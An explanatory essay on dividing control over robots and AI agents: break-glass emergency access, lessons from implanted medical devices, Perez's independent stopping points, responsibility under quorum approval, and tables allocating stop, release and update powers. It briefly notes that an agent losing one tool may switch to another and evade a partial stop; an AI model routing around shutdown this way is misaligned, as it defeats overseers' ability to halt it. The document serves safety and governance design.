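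Expiry needs particular care in robots because a credential can expire in the middle of a movement. If a carer's login expires while she is using a robot to lower a patient, the robot should let her finish the movement but not start another.

### Break-glass access and medical implants

Break-glass access lets someone bypass the normal permissions in an emergency and leaves a record for review. A firefighter who finds a robot in a stairwell could open a sealed cover and turn a key. The robot would sound an alarm, notify its owner and let the firefighter move it slowly for ten minutes. She could not view its camera recordings or change its software. Within a few days, someone outside her crew would read the log, ask why she used the key and replace any credential she had exposed.

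An emergency route helps people who could not have arranged access beforehand. It fails if an intruder can fake an emergency, or if nobody reads the logs and staff start using the route because it is quicker than logging in.

Researchers have debated this problem in medical implants for years. A pacemaker or implanted defibrillator corrects the heartbeat, and doctors can change its settings by radio with a device called a programmer. By 2014, researchers had demonstrated attacks on a commercial defibrillator and an insulin pump, according to *Security Mechanism Based on Hospital Authentication Server*. A password that keeps strangers out could also keep out a doctor if the patient is unconscious and nobody else knows it.

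*A Secure Proxy-based Access Control Scheme for Implantable Medical Devices* (2018) says that in an emergency, any qualified medic, including one the patient has never met, should be able to access an implant without the patient's help or an online check. *IMDfence* (2020) adds that a paramedic probably won't know the implant's make or model, so manufacturers would have to agree on a common standard. It also warns against turning off security in an emergency, because an attacker could fake one.

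Many early designs for medical implants gave access to anyone who could touch the patient or get very close. This is quick and works without a network, but *POKs Based Secure and Energy-Efficient Access Control for Implantable Medical Devices* (2018) objects that it cannot give different staff different powers. The paper's own design stores the ordinary credential on a card and uses the patient's iris in an emergency. A responder can scan the iris even if the patient is unconscious, but needs equipment to do so.

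Under *e-SAFE* (2018), the responder presses the patient's finger to the patient's phone to unlock it, then uses the phone to approve the responder's own device. A patient who has lost the phone can pair a new one, but the design gives responders no access if the patient is unconscious and the phone is missing, as could easily happen after a crash. Keeping the credentials on a hospital server means responders don't need the patient's belongings, but it requires a connection that may fail when the patient is far from home.

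The designers aimed for strong security that would use little of the implant's small battery. Mathematical proofs and energy measurements can support claims about both, but they cannot show whether a paramedic in a moving ambulance would gain access to the implant quickly enough. Timed drills with unfamiliar implants, missing phones and actors trying to fake an emergency would provide stronger evidence.

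Manufacturers adopted much less than researchers proposed. The 2014 paper reports that commercial implants at the time had no security mechanisms. In *Implantable Smart Technologies (IST)*, a medic explains that companies made it easy for doctors to read pacemakers remotely but did not let them reprogram the devices that way. He suggests that the companies feared liability if an intruder got in.

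Later repairs mostly closed security holes. *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices*, a review of safety notices from the US Food and Drug Administration, describes a 2018 update for Abbott's implanted defibrillators that fixed faults that could have let attackers change the devices' settings. Radio communication could be turned off in devices that could not take the update. The agency also warned that year about flaws in two Medtronic device programmers. *IMDfence* found in 2020 that commercial implants still had no true emergency access, though newer models may have it.

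The problem is easier for robots. A medic may need to change an implant's treatment, which takes detailed control, but most robot emergencies require only a stop, and the stop button needs no credential. Break-glass access is needed mainly to move a stopped robot. Designers can keep that power weak and local by using the same brake-release lever that frees trapped people. Firefighters, like paramedics, will still encounter unfamiliar models, so the lever should be in the same place and work the same way on every model.

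### Perez's independent stopping points

Perez divides control by location as well as by person. He identifies six places where somebody could interrupt an AI agent: the model, its connections to tools, the server that runs its program, the servers that run the model, the processors, and the power supply. Different companies often control these places, and no single company can reliably stop everything. Stopping the model prevents new instructions but does not recall those already sent, and a program that loses one tool may switch to another.

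He would require each party to maintain its means of stopping the system and to use it when ordered. Before deployment, the parties would adopt an interruption plan that binds everyone whose cooperation is needed to stop the system. Each command would have to carry proof of who sent it and that the sender was entitled to order that particular stop. The AI agent would have no part in deciding whether a valid command applied to it.

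Perez would let a public agency order infrastructure companies to interrupt a named activity to prevent serious, imminent harm. The order would have to give reasons, state the conditions for resuming, and expire after a short time unless renewed. Those affected could seek prompt review. Perez would also require physical equipment to have a marked manual control that anyone present could use, and would require a delay before some actions became irreversible. For robots, a delay could hold a major update long enough for other signers to object.

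The response to Conficker, a malicious program that began spreading between computers in November 2008, shows why he prefers duties to voluntary cooperation. Antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers formed a group to contain it, but one participant later said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to agree in writing with their suppliers on technical access and assistance, but those agreements need not cover what each party must do during a stop.

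Adding stopping points makes shutdown more reliable only if each one can stop the system alone. Suppose a robot has three independent ways to stop, each of which works 95% of the time. The robot fails to stop about once in 8,000 attempts if any one is enough, but about once in seven if all three have to work. A stop button, a remote stop and a heartbeat signal can substitute for one another, whereas ending a single activity may require disconnecting a cloud model, its tools and a server.

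An interruption plan for robots would therefore need to specify the order of the shutdown steps. A humanoid that depends on a cloud model should put down its load before the cloud company disconnects it. Until then, a separate controller in the robot has to reject any dangerous instructions from the model. Perez finds no such sequence in the existing laws and other AI governance instruments he surveyed. Manufacturers would have to work it out for each type of machine.

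### Whether shared control leaves nobody responsible

The main objection to dividing control is that each holder may be able to blame another. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) calls this the problem of many hands. Many people help build a computer system, so the visible cause of an accident may be far from the decision that led to it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that responsibility, control and knowledge are similarly fragmented, and that some suppliers of the tools AI agents use fall outside the main categories of the EU AI Act.

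Dividing shutdown powers among several holders can make harm harder to prevent, as well as making blame harder to assign afterward. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) discusses cases in which nobody can fairly take the blame or explain a decision, and others in which nobody is aware, able or motivated enough to prevent the harm. For example, three companies that could each halt a warehouse fleet may all be watching different screens, and none may notice the danger. After an accident, the blame may fall on the worker nearest the robot. Perez uses the term "liability sponge" for a person who takes the blame without having had real control.

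A more formal approach holds people responsible for a harm if they could have prevented it by acting differently. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) defines a decision procedure as having a responsibility gap if no single person could have done so. Quorum approval can create such a gap. If two of three holders must agree to stop a robot and all three ignore the alarm, none of them could have stopped it alone. All three would be responsible if any one of them could have stopped it.

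For release, by contrast, requiring all three holders to approve means that any one of them could have blocked a wrongful release. If only two must approve and all three do, no single refusal would have changed the result. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) proposes designing decisions so that at least a chosen number of agents are responsible for every harmful outcome. If that number is at least two, the procedure also guards against one rogue agent. By this test, making a system easy to stop and hard to release is good for accountability as well as safety.

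A practical compromise for release is to require one named person, such as a safety officer, and either of two others. The safety officer can block any wrongful release, so she is always responsible if one goes ahead. With the earlier figures, a needed release would succeed 89.1% of the time and a wrongful one would be possible 0.02% of the time. The main drawback is that the robot would stay off more often than if any two of the three could release it, because the safety officer is sometimes unavailable.

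People who can prevent a harm don't always do so. Every rider who passed Steven McCluskey could have pressed the escalator's stop button. Approvers may also sign without checking, which *Crisis Governance at the Joints* calls "rubber-stamping". If each honest holder approves a false request 20% of the time, an attacker who controls one credential has a 36% chance of getting a second approval from the other two. This raises the overall chance of a wrongful command under the two-of-three rule from 0.03% to about 1.1%.

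For a remote stop, the operator can name one person to act first and another to take over if the first doesn't respond within a few seconds. Either may still act at any time. For release, each approver can check something different, such as the robot itself or its logs. Assigning these duties makes it easier to establish who failed to do what, but it doesn't settle the philosophical question of how responsibility is shared. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) restricts its account of responsibility to a single supervisor because the analysis does not extend easily to several people sharing the task.

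### An allocation for three kinds of robot

The following table applies these ideas to a home humanoid, a warehouse fleet and a robotaxi. It is an illustration, not an established standard.

| Power | Home humanoid | Warehouse fleet | Robotaxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Anyone in the room | Anyone near the robot | Any passenger, or an official beside the car |
| Remote stop | Any adult user | Shift lead or remote supervisor | Any remote employee assigned to the car |
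| Override | An adult at home, or a remote helper whom that adult approves each time | The technician at the robot, or one remote supervisor if nobody is near it | One remote employee, or an official beside the car |
| Disablement | Owner after a theft; manufacturer and an outside safety body after a dangerous defect | Site operator for one robot; manufacturer and site operator for the fleet | Operator's safety officer, or the operator on a regulator's order |
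| Release | A household user after a harmless stop; an accredited repairer and a household user after an injury | Shift lead, once the technician has removed any lock | One remote employee after a harmless stop; safety officer and an inspector after a crash |
| Updates | Manufacturer and an outside tester | Manufacturer and site operator, after a trial on a few robots | Manufacturer and a separate safety team, in stages |

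Running each power against four kinds of failure shows where the allocation is weak:

| Power | Lost credential | Compromised manufacturer | Abusive household member | Network failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Still works | Still works if its circuit is separate | He can stop the robot needlessly | Still works |
| Remote stop | Another holder sends it | An intruder may halt many robots | He can interrupt help from a distance | Does not arrive; the robot follows its fallback |
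| Override | Someone at the robot pairs a new device | Local approval blocks the intruder | He can force or fake approval | Works only at the robot |
| Disablement | A recovery code or second official replaces it | The intruder needs a second signature | He can lock the robot if he owns it | A new lock does not arrive |
| Release | A spare holder approves | The intruder still needs someone on site or a second approver | He can restart it after a harmless stop, but not alone after an injury | Needs approvals that work offline |
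| Updates | A spare signing key replaces it | The second signer can refuse | He can refuse a new feature, but not weaken the safety controller | The robot keeps its old software |

An abusive household member is the hardest problem for the home humanoid. He can approve his own remote access, and the switch that blocks that access protects another adult only once he has left the room. If he owns the robot, he could also lock it to punish a partner who needs it to get out of bed. The manufacturer's support line should therefore be able to restore basic assistance for that partner without giving her access to his recordings.

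An outside tester's second signature on updates protects the home robot from a compromised manufacturer only if the robot checks that signature. A small manufacturer may struggle to pay for the tester, and families would wait longer for improvements. The same tester would probably work for many companies, so the loss of its key could weaken them all at once. Keeping each robot's force and speed limits in a separate controller reduces the harm if both signatures fail.

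An abusive relative who learns the password of an employee at the warehouse would still have to get past the site's doors to use a local override, but with a shift lead's login he could stop the fleet from home. Software should therefore limit a single remote stop to one area and require a second approval to stop the whole building, unless there is immediate danger. If releasing stopped robots required a distant supervisor, a network failure would leave the whole fleet idle, so the shift lead should have a physical key that works at each robot.

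The person who pays for a robotaxi ride may be the passenger's abusive partner. Under the table's division of powers, he cannot stop or redirect the car from his phone, and the service should let the passenger hide the route from him and change the destination from inside the car. A compromised operator is more dangerous, because its remote staff share the same systems and an intruder might impersonate all of them. The car itself should refuse commands to stop on a railway crossing or drive into a closed road, no matter how many approvals they have.

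If the network fails, two employees cannot approve a robotaxi's release remotely, so an official beside a stuck car needs a local control to move it. A thief who broke the seal on that control could use it too. Limiting the control to walking speed and a few hundred metres would let a firefighter clear the road without giving a thief a working car.
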